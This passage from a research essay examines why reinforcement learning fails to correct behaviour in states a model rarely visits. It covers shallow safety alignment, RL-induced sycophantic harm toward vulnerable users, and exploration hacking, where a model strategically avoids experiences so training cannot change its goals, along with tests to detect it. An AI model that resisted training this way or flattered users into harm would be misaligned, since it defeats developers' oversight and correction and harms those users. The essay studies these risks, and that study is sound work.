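Qi and colleagues filled the gap by adding the missing states to the training data. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight away, and otherwise they gave it the request and the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. They also included ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

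| Starting point | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens into a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples that included the right states were enough to change behaviour that the original safety training had barely affected.

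A fixed set of examples covers only some of the ways an answer can go wrong, so *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects starting states from the model being trained. A second model marks the point where the trained model's reasoning first becomes unsafe. The method stores the text up to that point, later restarts the trained model from there, and rewards it if the final answer is safe. New entries replace the oldest ones, so the stored text reflects the model's current mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report better recovery than with fixed examples, especially on kinds of requests absent from the training data.

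This method can collect only mistakes that the model still makes. If the model always refuses from the first word, the store stays empty and training goes back to ordinary prompts. The method suits reasoning models that still drift into unsafe reasoning better than models that have learned to avoid those states but would still behave badly in them.

### Other reasons why late tokens change so little

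Qi and colleagues found that behaviour deep in an answer hardly changed. They measured finished models, and Meta had not published the full training pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they can't tell whether this happened because training rarely or never reached those later parts of an answer or for some other reason.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that also applies when the states are in the training data. After the first few words of a refusal or a harmful answer, a language model can already predict the rest quite well. Supervised training raises the logit of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.8 for a token at 20% and 0.01 for one at 99%. Most of the training signal therefore falls on the first few tokens, where the next token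 is still hard to predict.

They prove a version of this for supervised training and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO differs from the case of missing visits because the rejected answers put harmful states in the training data. The training signal in those states can still be weak if the model is nearly certain how the harmful answer continues. Likewise, in the room example, a habit the learner follows 99% of the time changes slowly even if the learner enters the room every time.

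The proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. A push of 0.5 is smaller than one of 0.8, but it isn't close to zero. The effect probably contributes to shallow safety training, but these measurements don't show that it accounts for most of it.

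Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, attributes the missing gradient to zero advantage instead of unvisited states. If the first ten tokens determine an answer's harm score, later tokens can't change it, so their advantage is zero. Young proves that these later positions get no gradient from the harm score, however often the model visits them. How far this applies depends on the scoring. If a scorer gives credit for stopping halfway through a harmful answer, later tokens can still change the score.

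Recovery examples would work under all of these explanations. They supply the missing states, they train refusals that are unlikely under the model in those states, and they don't depend on a score for the whole answer. Their success is therefore good evidence that the gap can be closed, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. A better test of the cause would add harmful beginnings to on-policy training without changing the reward. If missing visits were the main cause, this should help a great deal, provided that the model sometimes recovers and receives a higher reward when it does.

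### When missing samples protect good behaviour

On-policy RL can't reinforce a harmful act that the policy never samples, even if the reward would favour it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether this protects models from a badly chosen reward.

They used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model played the users and rewarded answers according to how satisfied each user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that pleased them now and harmed them later. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were. The main measure was how much more harmful a model became towards gameable users than towards the others.

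| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encouraging an existing problem, such as substance abuse | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Encouraging a harmful act the user hasn't tried before | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | +0.72 |

In Therapy Talk, larger models mostly stayed safe. Eshuijs and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had not gone through chat and safety training, and both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. This suggests that safety training, rather than size, protected the larger models, but the evidence comes from two models in one environment.

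Safe answers, such as asking the user questions, could also earn high rewards in Therapy Talk. Larger models may have stayed safe partly because they were better at finding these answers, not only because they never sampled harmful ones. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that off-policy training would bypass the protection, but their main experiments don't compare it with on-policy training.

The protection failed in the other two environments, where larger models became more harmful. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The link approached the negative one in Therapy Talk only after they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of users. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit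 signs that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting from a user's tone that flattery will be rewarded.

The protection can also fail partway through training. Qwen1.5-4B showed no increase in harm for the first half of its Therapy Talk training, then became more harmful than the two smaller Qwen models. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions all started with a harm gap of zero, but the two larger ones stayed much safer. Samples taken before training didn't reliably predict which models would stay safe.

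Such samples can mislead because a harmful answer can be too rare to show up in a test but common enough for training to reinforce. Each run produced 3,000 answers, about 1,500 of them to gameable users. If a model gives a clearly harmful answer to one such user in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that at least one appears during training. At one in 100,000, the chance is about 1.5%. A test of 100 answers would probably contain none in either case. This calculation is simplified, since real harm comes in degrees and one rewarded answer isn't enough to establish a habit.

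### Skills and dispositions

Finishing a Countdown solution is a skill, but how a model continues partway into a harmful answer depends on its disposition, meaning which of several things it tends to do when it can do all of them. Llama-2-7B-Chat was able to write a refusal but often didn't after five tokens of a harmful answer.

Shared parameters extend skills to unvisited states more reliably than they extend dispositions. Arithmetic works the same way after every opening, so practice after "7 ×" can improve what the model does after "4 ×". A disposition can call for different behaviour in neighbouring states. Training a model to refuse at the start of an answer doesn't train it to stop in the middle of one, and ordinary text contains many answers that continue as they began. A developer can't assume that good behaviour will spread to unvisited states just because competence did.

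The evidence about dispositions is also less direct. Zhou and Li followed particular openings through training and tested them after the model had stopped using them. Qi and colleagues compared finished models with their starting points. Their comparison shows that a disposition survived safety training, but it doesn't show when the model stopped visiting the states where the disposition appears. Researchers could fill this gap with Zhou and Li's method by starting a model partway into an unwanted behaviour at every checkpoint and recording what it does next. If missing visits preserve the disposition, it should weaken while the model still reaches those states by itself, then level off once the model stops reaching them.

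## Passive persistence and strategic avoidance

Llama-2-7B-Chat rarely got partway into a harmful answer, and nothing Qi and colleagues measured suggests it was trying to protect its behaviour there from training. But a model that refused at the first word to prevent training from changing how it would continue a harmful answer would have produced the same refusals and earned the same rewards. The policy gradient would be the same in both cases, because it depends on how often the model visits a state, regardless of why.

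The difference between passive persistence and strategic avoidance matters when a developer tries to change the learner. If the learner avoids a state out of habit, it will keep avoiding it in the same way whatever the developer plans. If it avoids the state to prevent being changed, its behaviour may depend on what it predicts the developer will do, and the success of any remedy may depend on that prediction too.

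### Four causes of a missing visit

| Case | Why the learner stays out of the room | What would bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | It seldom comes across the door | Starting it near the door more often |
| Learned avoidance | Earlier visits brought penalties | The same training without those penalties |
| Unrelated drive | A drive steers it elsewhere for its own reasons | Removing whatever triggers the drive |
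| Strategic avoidance | It predicts that a visit would change it | Convincing it that a visit wouldn't change it |

A state can go unvisited because it is rare, without the learner doing anything to avoid it. If developers train a model only on English prompts, it gets no training on requests in Faroese, however badly it would handle them. In the room example, the learner had learned to avoid the room. An unrelated drive can also keep the learner out, even if it has never been penalized in the room, for instance because it always heads for a garden next door.

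Rarity, learned avoidance and unrelated drives are forms of passive persistence because none of them requires the learner to represent its own training. Strategic avoidance requires the learner to predict that visiting a state would change it, and to avoid the state because of that prediction. A chess program that rejects a move because it predicts a loss doesn't meet this requirement, since it hasn't predicted any change in how it will play.

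### Two people who refuse a drug

Suppose one person has never taken heroin because needles make them feel sick, and another because they expect to become addicted. If someone offers them an injection that feels the same as heroin but can't cause addiction, the first person will still refuse because of the needle, while the second may accept. Only the second person was strategically avoiding heroin. The first was acting on an unrelated drive, or on learned avoidance if needles make them feel sick because of a painful injection in childhood.

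Even a person who fears addiction may be avoiding only a penalty, if all they dread is the withdrawal symptoms. They are avoiding a change in what they want if they dread wanting the drug more than their work or their family.

The foresight can also belong to someone else. Parents who foresee how addiction would change their child may teach the child that drugs are disgusting, and the child may grow up avoiding them out of disgust alone. A language model could likewise absorb a reluctance from human writing without predicting anything about its own training. Strategic avoidance can also become passive, as when a person who once thought hard about addiction now refuses drugs out of habit.

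Other people have more than one reason for refusing. Someone who both hates needles and fears addiction will still refuse if only one of those reasons is removed, so a tester who removes only the fear of addiction will wrongly conclude that it played no part.

A person who cares about studying mathematics might take a drug before an evening of study, enjoy it, and get nothing done. The enjoyment makes them more likely to take it again, but they have also learned that it ruins study. If their drive to study is strong enough, they will refuse the drug next time without considering how repeated use would change what they want. This is still passive persistence, although it protects the drive to study about as well as a deliberate plan would.

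Predicting a change doesn't always lead to avoidance either. People go to anger management classes because they expect the classes to change them.

### Drives that keep themselves going

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, is one account of where drives come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes human values as influences, built up by reinforcement, that affect decisions in particular contexts. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds by reinforcing the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or to tell a joke. This creates a drive towards friendship that becomes active in similar situations. Pope and Turner call this kind of drive a shard.

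Shard theory also covers artificial networks. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 describe shards as computations that steer behaviour when the context activates them. If a shard leads to reinforcement, training strengthens the circuits behind it, and similar inputs become more likely to trigger it.

A drive can perpetuate itself without foresight. For example, a drive to see friends leads to an invitation and then an enjoyable evening, which strengthens the drive. An evening alone with a book might have been even more enjoyable, but because it never happens, it can't strengthen a competing drive.

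The room example shows how much this can matter. When walking away earned nothing, a learner that started with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9 corrected its habit. Suppose walking away now leads to a garden with a reward of +1. The expected return is *p*(1−2*q*) + (1−*p*), and its derivative with respect to the logit of entering is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = -2\,p(1-p)\,q$$

This is negative for every *q* above zero, so entering never becomes the better choice. The derivative for the bad act doesn't change, and the same method as before gives the quantity that gradient flow keeps constant:

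$$u + e^u - \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \frac{1}{1-q}$$

From the same starting point, the bad act takes about 8,400 units of time instead of 48 to reach a probability of 50%. By then, the chance of entering the room has fallen to about one in 10,000. Unlike the original learner, this one then keeps visiting the room less and less. Its return approaches the true maximum of 1, so even a developer who knows the best possible score would see nothing wrong.

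Some drives will therefore look as if they were designed to protect themselves. Suppose a learner starts with 100 bad habits, ten of which happen to steer it away from the situations in which training would penalise them. If training removes 95% of the other 90 and leaves those ten alone, about 70% of the surviving habits will be self-protecting, even though none of them involves a plan. Passive persistence thus predicts that most of the bad habits a developer finds after training will be ones that avoid correction.

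This argument doesn't depend on all of shard theory. The garden example needs only a learner that repeats what earned it reward, and policy gradient methods produce such learners by construction. The full theory is more ambitious. It is a verbal theory with no agreed way to measure a drive, and its picture of people is disputed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects that human brains do much besides reinforcement learning, and that people's fear of death and concern for their children's success don't fit the idea that all desires come from reinforcement learning.

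### Raspberries and blueberries

Turner also described how a learner could avoid training on purpose. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, and that a trained learner won't necessarily pursue reward itself. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy seem to contradict this, because a method that met their conditions would eventually send the learner across the world to take a drug that carried a huge reward. Turner replies that real learners don't meet those conditions, because a learner that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

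In the comments under the essay, Christiano objected that gradient descent favours policies that earn more reward, so it should tend to find learners that choose actions because they expect reward. Turner answered with an example whose premises are roughly these:

1. Past training gave the learner 1 point for each raspberry, and it now steers towards raspberries.
2. A new task puts a blueberry worth 100 points at the end of a maze.
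3. The learner predicts that if it reached the blueberry, the experience would enter its training data and the update would make it steer towards blueberries.
4. It predicts that it would then collect fewer raspberries.
5. It chooses between futures by how many raspberries they contain.
6. Its own policy determines whether it ever tries the maze.

The learner therefore stays out of the maze. Its data contain no blueberries, so the expected update towards them is zero, and the same reasoning applies in the next episode.

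The argument is valid, but the example doesn't isolate strategic avoidance. The maze contains no raspberries, so a learner that steers by raspberries would ignore the maze because of that unrelated drive, even if it made no predictions about training.

The prediction matters if the maze also contains something the learner favours. Suppose it holds two raspberries besides the blueberry, while staying out yields one. A learner without foresight goes in, while one with foresight first compares the extra raspberry with what it would later lose because of the update. If the update would reduce its reward by a tenth of a raspberry in every later episode, and the learner discounts each further episode by a factor of 0.9, the total loss is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 raspberries. That is less than the one raspberry it gains, so it goes in. With a factor of 0.99, the loss is 9.9 raspberries and it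 stays out. A learner that chooses based only on what happens within the current episode goes in regardless of what it predicts about training.

The size of the update matters too. With PPO's limit of 20% per batch, an action that starts with a probability of 1% needs about 22 batches to reach 50%, and each of those batches has to contain the action. A learner that predicted this correctly would have little reason to avoid a single visit, but more reason to avoid visiting regularly.

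Strategic avoidance also depends on timing. If the learner had found the blueberry early in training, before it could predict the effects of an update, it might have learned to seek blueberries. Turner makes the same point about people, advising parents to keep cocaine away from children who are too young to understand addiction.

### Would it go for the reward instead?

The commenter jacob_cannell objected that the learner has a strange combination of abilities. If it can predict how a reward of 100 would change it, it can also predict the reward, and any sensible learner that plans with a model of the world would then pursue that reward. Cannell bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of an Atari game and plans with it, would take the blueberry. On this view, people resist drugs because pleasure is only one part of what they plan for.

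Turner replied that long before people knew anything about reward circuitry, they could see that indulging a vice makes a person more likely to indulge it again. In Turner's view, such a rough prediction is enough. Turner presented the example as a set of conditions sufficient for avoidance, but was unsure when a real learner would meet them.

Another commenter defended the example by distinguishing what a learner predicts from how it chooses plans. The learner may predict the reward accurately but rank its plans with a learned value function, which can differ from the reward. Designers have good reasons to build learners this way, because a chess program, for example, has to choose between positions long before it can foresee checkmate, so it needs learned estimates of which positions are promising.

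Cannell answered that EfficientZero already uses a learned value function and would still take the blueberry, because a plan with a high predicted reward raises the value the program assigns to it. If it avoided every plan that would change its values, it could never learn from a newly discovered good plan and wouldn't work at all. Cannell accepted that a value function can get stuck, and gave compulsive habits in people as an example, but denied that this has to happen often.

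The two sides are mostly describing different learners:

| What ranks the plans | Without foresight of the update | With foresight of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | Enters the maze | Enters the maze |
| Raspberries, with none in the maze | Stays out | Stays out |
| Raspberries, with two in the maze | Enters the maze | Stays out if the later loss is larger |

Cannell is right about the first row, and EfficientZero probably belongs there, since its planning adds up predicted rewards. Turner's argument concerns the other two rows. The objection applies less to a language model trained with PPO or GRPO, because the model has no built-in step that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest. It could still have learned to choose plans that way, as Christiano expects capable models to do. The lack of a built-in step also doesn't show that the model has a stable goal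 of its own to protect.

### Incomplete exploration

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like models of AI, thinks avoidance is a by-product of foresight, which designers need anyway. In the same discussion, he pointed out that a learner that explored perfectly would try dropping an anvil on its own head, and would take cocaine many times and become addicted. Designers would therefore want a learner that explores only when it has some motivation to, and that can use foresight in deciding. But the foresight that lets it avoid the anvil also lets it avoid cocaine, an experience that would change what it pursues.

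Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration could explain why a learner would pursue the task instead of the reward, because the two would have to match perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Byrnes answered that they need to match only in the early examples. A learner trained on those might come to pursue the task, the reward or both, and it's hard to predict which. If it came to pursue the task and later understood its situation, it could deliberately avoid the unusual cases in which the task and the reward differ.

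Lukas Finnveden raised a difficulty with strategic avoidance. If the reward differs from the task only in rare cases, such as when the learner seizes control of the reward, the learner can avoid those cases. But human ratings may differ slightly from the task almost everywhere, because the learner can nearly always score a little higher by aiming its answer at what the rater will like. The learner then can't avoid correction without avoiding its work altogether.

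Byrnes agreed that small differences would favour pursuing the reward if nothing else mattered, but noted that other parts of training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, can favour a policy that earns slightly less. Neither gave numbers. Finnveden's point still limits strategic avoidance to behaviours penalised mainly in states the learner does not need to visit.

One reader asked why a learner that pursues raspberries wouldn't take the blueberry to collect the reward, so that training leaves its goal alone. Byrnes thought the answer depends on what training acts on. If training keeps or discards whole policies at the end of each episode, a high reward helps the current policy survive, whatever its goal. If training strengthens the particular tendency that produced the reward, taking the blueberry strengthens the tendency to take blueberries. A learner with the same goal and foresight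 could therefore seek the reward under one training method and avoid it under another.

Byrnes did not propose any of this as a way to make AI safe. Avoidance might keep a learner from becoming obsessed with reward, but it could also lock in the learner's goals before they match what the developers intended.

### Exploration hacking

Researchers now call this kind of strategic avoidance exploration hacking. The AI researcher Richard Ngo first listed it as a form of gradient hacking, in which a model knows something about where training could lead that the training algorithm doesn't use, and uses that knowledge to influence its own training. In the first example in Ngo's *Gradient hacking*, a policy knows that certain actions would earn more reward but doesn't take them, so training can't reinforce them.

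Ngo originally called the whole phenomenon gradient hacking, then renamed it credit hacking and kept "gradient hacking" for exploiting gradient descent itself. Under the newer terms, exploration hacking and gradient hacking are both forms of credit hacking. An exploration hacker influences which experiences enter the data, while a gradient hacker influences what the optimiser does with that data. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking* (2026) makes much the same distinction. The two can overlap, because a learner that chooses its own data also affects the optimiser indirectly.

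Ngo also doubts that the broad category is natural. A model might know that taking over a data centre would earn a high reward but never do it because it has learned to obey people. Ngo's definition counts this as hacking, even though the model is just acting on a learned goal. The four cases make the distinction clearer. If the model would refuse just as firmly when it expected no update, its obedience is an unrelated drive and the refusal is not strategic.

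*A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking* breaks the phenomenon down into five conditions, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

| Condition | What the model has to do | Role in passive persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Training awareness | Recognise that it is in training and that scores on its outputs will change it | Not needed |
| Strategic reasoning propensity | Tend to consider how its present actions affect later outcomes | Not needed |
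| Strategic reasoning capability | Work out a plan that would serve its aims | Not needed |
| Strategic action propensity | Carry out the plan reliably | Absent |
| Resistance to training | Keep this up throughout training and get the outcome it planned | Only the outcome, without a plan |

Passive persistence doesn't require the first three conditions, but they may still be present. A capable model can know that it is in training and reason well about it while a bad habit survives for unrelated reasons. In passive persistence, avoidance is never part of a plan, so evidence that a model understands its training doesn't show that its avoidance is strategic.

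The last condition is hard to meet. If a training run samples 100,000 answers, a model that takes the avoided action once in 10,000 answers will take it about ten times. To have only a 10% chance of taking it during the run, the model has to lower the probability to about one in a million per answer. A few slips may not matter, since each update is small, but the model has to keep following its plan while training changes the parameters that produce it.

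Jang, Falck and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to under-explore could resist later reinforcement learning, but the frontier models they audited showed no spontaneous tendency to do so.

Strategic avoidance, as defined by the four cases, is slightly broader than exploration hacking. A person who fears addiction predicts a change and avoids it, but needn't know anything about scores or updates. Similarly, a learner could have a rough expectation that certain experiences would change it, and avoid them, without recognising that it is in training.

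The framework's formal definition, however, includes some passive cases. It requires that a policy almost never produce the desired answers on some share of its training prompts, even though it could. A policy counts as able if a prompt with a similar meaning would bring out those answers, or if a policy with similar parameters would give them. The definition doesn't depend on why the probability is low, so a measurement that satisfied it would not establish the cause. Zhou and Li's Countdown model comes close to fitting, since it had stopped using openings that its own earlier checkpoint still used. Whether it fits exactly depends on how similar the two sets of parameters have to be. There is no sign that it dropped those openings to influence its training.

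### Telling the cases apart

The reward curve can't show why a policy doesn't visit a state, because expected reward depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two learners visit every state equally often at each stage of training and act the same way there, their expected curves are identical, even if they miss some states for different reasons. A model that strategically avoided every rewarded answer would produce a flat curve, and so would a model that couldn't do the task at all.

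The developer can rule out some causes by checking the history of visits. Learned avoidance requires earlier penalties, so if the learner avoided the room from the start, something else was probably responsible. But penalties elsewhere can also teach the learner to avoid the room. In an example from Turner, someone who already runs away from wolves meets a bear, gets frightened, and learns to run away from large furry animals in general, including ones they have never met. The developer therefore has to look for penalties in similar states as well as in the room itself.

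The easiest explanation to test for an unvisited state is that the learner rarely gets the chance to enter it. The developer can start more episodes next to the state, and if the learner then enters at a normal rate, the cause was a lack of opportunity. To test for learned avoidance, the developer can train a second copy from the beginning without the penalties in that state. Removing the penalties at the end of training is little help, because a learner that no longer enters the state can't discover that they are gone. To test for an unrelated drive, the developer can remove whatever attracts the learner elsewhere and see whether it then enters the state.

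To identify strategic avoidance, the developer has to separate the penalty from the expected update, since a room that penalises the learner usually also changes it. The maze with two raspberries separates them because a visit gives the learner more of what it currently favours but makes it favour something else later. A learner that avoids penalties will go in, while one that avoids the expected update will stay out. The learner's first choices are the most informative, because an update may change what it favours. The developer also needs to know what the learner favours to begin with, which is much harder to establish for a language model than for a program that collects raspberries.

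In a simpler test, the room stays the same, and the developer tells the learner in some episodes that the data will be used for training and in others that it won't. The learner's parameters stay fixed throughout. If it enters the room more often when told the data won't be used, its avoidance depends on what it predicts about training. The test also needs control episodes with an equally prominent but irrelevant notice, since a language model may react to almost any change in its prompt.

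A difference that survives this control is good evidence of strategic avoidance. If there is no difference, the avoidance may be passive, the learner may not believe the notice, or it may have a second reason to stay out, like the person who hates needles and also fears addiction.

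## Exploration: making the learner go there itself

Exploration methods get a learner to visit states it would not otherwise reach by changing how it chooses actions. Some add randomness and others reward the learner for reaching new states, and the choice of method affects which states it reaches. Policy churn also causes occasional visits to unvisited states, but nobody controls which ones.

### A minimum chance for every action

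The simplest rule makes the learner act at random in a fixed share of its moves, so that no action's probability falls below some floor. Suppose the training program makes the learner enter the room in at least 5% of episodes. With *q* at 0.99, the corrective gradient for the bad act is then about 0.001, which is 50 times larger than at *p* = 0.001. If *p* starts at 0.5, the habit falls to 50% after roughly 1,000 units of time, compared with 10²¹ without the floor. The difference is so large because the floor keeps *p* from shrinking below 5%, so training in the room continues at the same rate for as long as the habit lasts.

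Each forced visit reduces reward by 0.98 on average, which comes to about 0.05 per episode. Developers usually lower the floor during training, because a learner that keeps acting at random can't settle on the best policy. If they remove it while *q* is still above 0.5, the learner goes back to avoiding the room.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus pays the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. If *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the choice at the door and τ is the weight of the bonus, the learner at the door maximises −0.98*p* + τ*H*(*p*). The best chance of entering is then

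$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.98/\tau}}$$

The probability of entering the room is about 0.00006 for τ = 0.1 and 0.12 for τ = 0.5. No value of τ makes entering more likely than not while the room has a negative expected return.

Starting from *p* = 0.5, the habit takes about 300,000 units of time to fall to 50% with τ = 0.1, and about 400 with τ = 0.5. The first figure is calculated with exact averages. In practice, at *p* = 0.00006, about 94% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no visit. The drawback of the larger bonus is that the learner keeps staying out 12% of the time even after it has lost the habit completely.

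Agarwal and colleagues analyse a variant called the log barrier, which, unlike an entropy bonus, also acts in states the policy doesn't visit. It adds λ times the average of log π(*a*|*s*) over all states and actions to the objective. In the room example, this changes the logit of the bad act at the rate −(λ/2)(*q* − ½). With λ = 0.1 and *q* = 0.99, the push is more than 1,000 times as strong as the corrective gradient at *p* = 0.001.

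But the log barrier pushes every habit towards 50%, including good ones, because it contains no information about what earns reward in the room. The convergence rate that Agarwal and colleagues prove for it still depends on the mismatch coefficient. The log barrier also requires an average over all states, which for a language model would mean all possible texts, and nobody could compute that.

### Bonuses for going somewhere new

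A developer can also reward the learner directly for entering the room. With a bonus *b*, entering has an expected return of *b* − (2*q* − 1), so at *q* = 0.99 training favours it only if *b* exceeds 0.98. The bonus has to last until *q* falls below 0.5, when entering becomes worthwhile without it.

The bonus also works only when the learner visits the room, because the derivative for the door contains the factor *p*. At *p* = 0.001, a bonus of 2 takes about 1,000 units of time to bring the chance of entering back to one half. The bonus therefore works much faster if the developer adds it before the learner starts avoiding the room.

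Count-based bonuses shrink as the learner revisits a state or repeats an action, typically in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* visits. *Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) reports that earlier work showed that methods whose bonus shrinks faster than this lose the standard guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy efficiently.

A bonus of 1/√*n* exceeds 0.98 only on the first visit to the room. If each visit produces one update with a step size of 0.1, the habit takes about 540 visits to fall to 50%. To favour entering throughout that time, the bonus would have to start at about 18, when the largest reward in the problem is 1. Count-based bonuses last about as long as a learner takes to find out what a state is worth. The learner in the room finds that out within a few visits but needs hundreds more to change what it does there.

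Counting visits stops working when the learner almost never sees the same state twice. Prediction-error bonuses replace the count with a measure of unfamiliarity. In random network distillation (RND), a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of another network whose random weights never change, and the learner's bonus is the remaining error. The error is large for unfamiliar inputs and shrinks as the small network trains on them. The bonus can therefore disappear before the habit has changed, as a count-based bonus can.

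### Optimism under uncertainty

Optimistic methods assume that anything the learner hasn't tried enough is as good as possible. In R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the learner starts with a model of its environment in which every action in every state returns the maximum reward. It follows the best plan under this model and corrects the model as it observes what happens.

In the room example, R-MAX would enter, try both acts, and learn that one gives −1 and the other +1. It would then plan to enter and do the good act. The habit disappears because R-MAX computes its choice from the model each time instead of gradually adjusting its initial probabilities.

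*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced an earlier algorithm, E³. It treats a state as known once it has visited that state often enough, then either uses the known states to earn reward or heads for an unknown one. Both algorithms provably need a number of actions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They achieve this by keeping separate records for each state, which is impractical for a language model whose states are long texts.

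### When the room is many steps away

Random exploration rarely reaches a room behind several doors, because the chances of passing each door multiply. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves that in some problems with *S* states and *A* actions, a learner that explores at random at a fixed rate has at least an even chance of needing on the order of *A*^*S* exploratory moves to find a good policy. With 4 actions and 20 states, that is about a trillion moves. The proof uses a chain in which all actions but one return the learner to the start.

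Directed exploration avoids this multiplication. A bonus for reaching the second door raises the value of going through the first, so the learner learns to go through it on purpose. Its next random deviation then starts from the second door instead of the first.

But the learner can forget how to get back once the bonus has faded. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, address this with a policy cover, a collection of all the policies that training has produced so far. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

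1. Run an earlier policy for a random length of time, then let the policy in training take over from wherever it stopped.
2. Give a large bonus for states and actions that the earlier policies rarely reached.
3. Add the resulting policy to the collection.

If the first policy enters the room half the time and nine later ones never do, the cover still reaches the room in 5% of episodes. The algorithm also uses the natural policy gradient, so the size of the correction doesn't shrink with the visit rate.

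Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues prove that the number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of a tabular problem, even if every episode starts in the same state. The mismatch coefficient no longer appears in the bound because the cover replaces a broad starting distribution. Miani and colleagues obtain a similar result with a different algorithm, which gives the maximum reward for rarely visited states and none for other states. They show that any states still rarely visited afterwards are ones the best policy can't visit often either, so mistakes there can't reduce the expected return much.

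*PC-PG* also reports a test with two long chains. At each step, nine of ten actions lead to a dead end, and the right action carries a small penalty, so giving up early looks better at first. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. These are the shares of 20 runs that found the better reward:

| Method | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
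| PPO with an RND bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Policy cover | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent with the RND bonus usually reached the end of one chain. Its policy then became nearly deterministic, and it stopped exploring the other chain, which was the better one half the time. The policy cover avoided this by keeping the earlier policies.

### Exploration in language models

Language models explore mainly by sampling tokens at random, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Developers can adjust this randomness with an entropy bonus or a sampling temperature. A temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. At *T* = 1.5, a 0.1% chance of entering the room becomes about 1%. But the temperature applies to every token in the answer, including those where any alternative to the most likely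 token is a mistake.

Training tends to reduce this randomness because it makes successful answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Long-MDR* (2026) recommends adding pressure to explore only once the reward has stopped rising and entropy is still falling, since early training already explores a lot. The developer first returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse, which also restores the probabilities that a bonus needs to work.

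More randomness doesn't guarantee more useful variety. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), the agent with the highest entropy at the end of training solved fewer tasks within 16 attempts than another agent did.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) adds a bonus for rare final answers, equal to 1/√*N* for an answer that the model has given *N* times. Final answers can be counted, unlike whole texts, because a mathematics question produced fewer than 50 different answers on average, even after many samples.

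Models trained with this bonus solved more of the training questions, but didn't consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to answers already known to be wrong hurts generalisation. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the model gets a reward for an answer it has given fewer than four times and a penalty for one it has given more often.

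Penalising repetition within a group of eight answers raised the average number of different answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions. On solved questions, the number stayed at about 2.3.

Song and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the model's answers to questions it had never solved. Those questions produce no reward-based update, so this loss of variety must have spread from the questions it had solved. After enough training, the model had solved fewer of its training questions than the original model solved with the same number of samples.

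A bonus can also reward differences in how the model represents its answers. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the model's last-layer features over all tokens of an answer to get a vector *h*, and add a bonus proportional to

$$h^{\top}\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1} h$$

The sum runs over all answers in the group, λ is a small constant, and *I* is the identity matrix. The bonus is large when *h* points in a direction that few of the other answers share. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a Qwen model trained with this bonus solved as many problems within 80 attempts as one trained with GRPO did within 256.

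Tuyls and colleagues also found that the original model assigned lower probability to the new answers than to its own, but higher probability to the GRPO model's answers. They take this as a sign that exploration goes beyond sharpening what the model could already do. It's only weak evidence for new abilities, since the original model could still have given an unlikely answer. Their clearest result is that the bonus preserved or improved the original model's success rate over many attempts, while ordinary GRPO lowered it.

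### Separating the explorer from the final model

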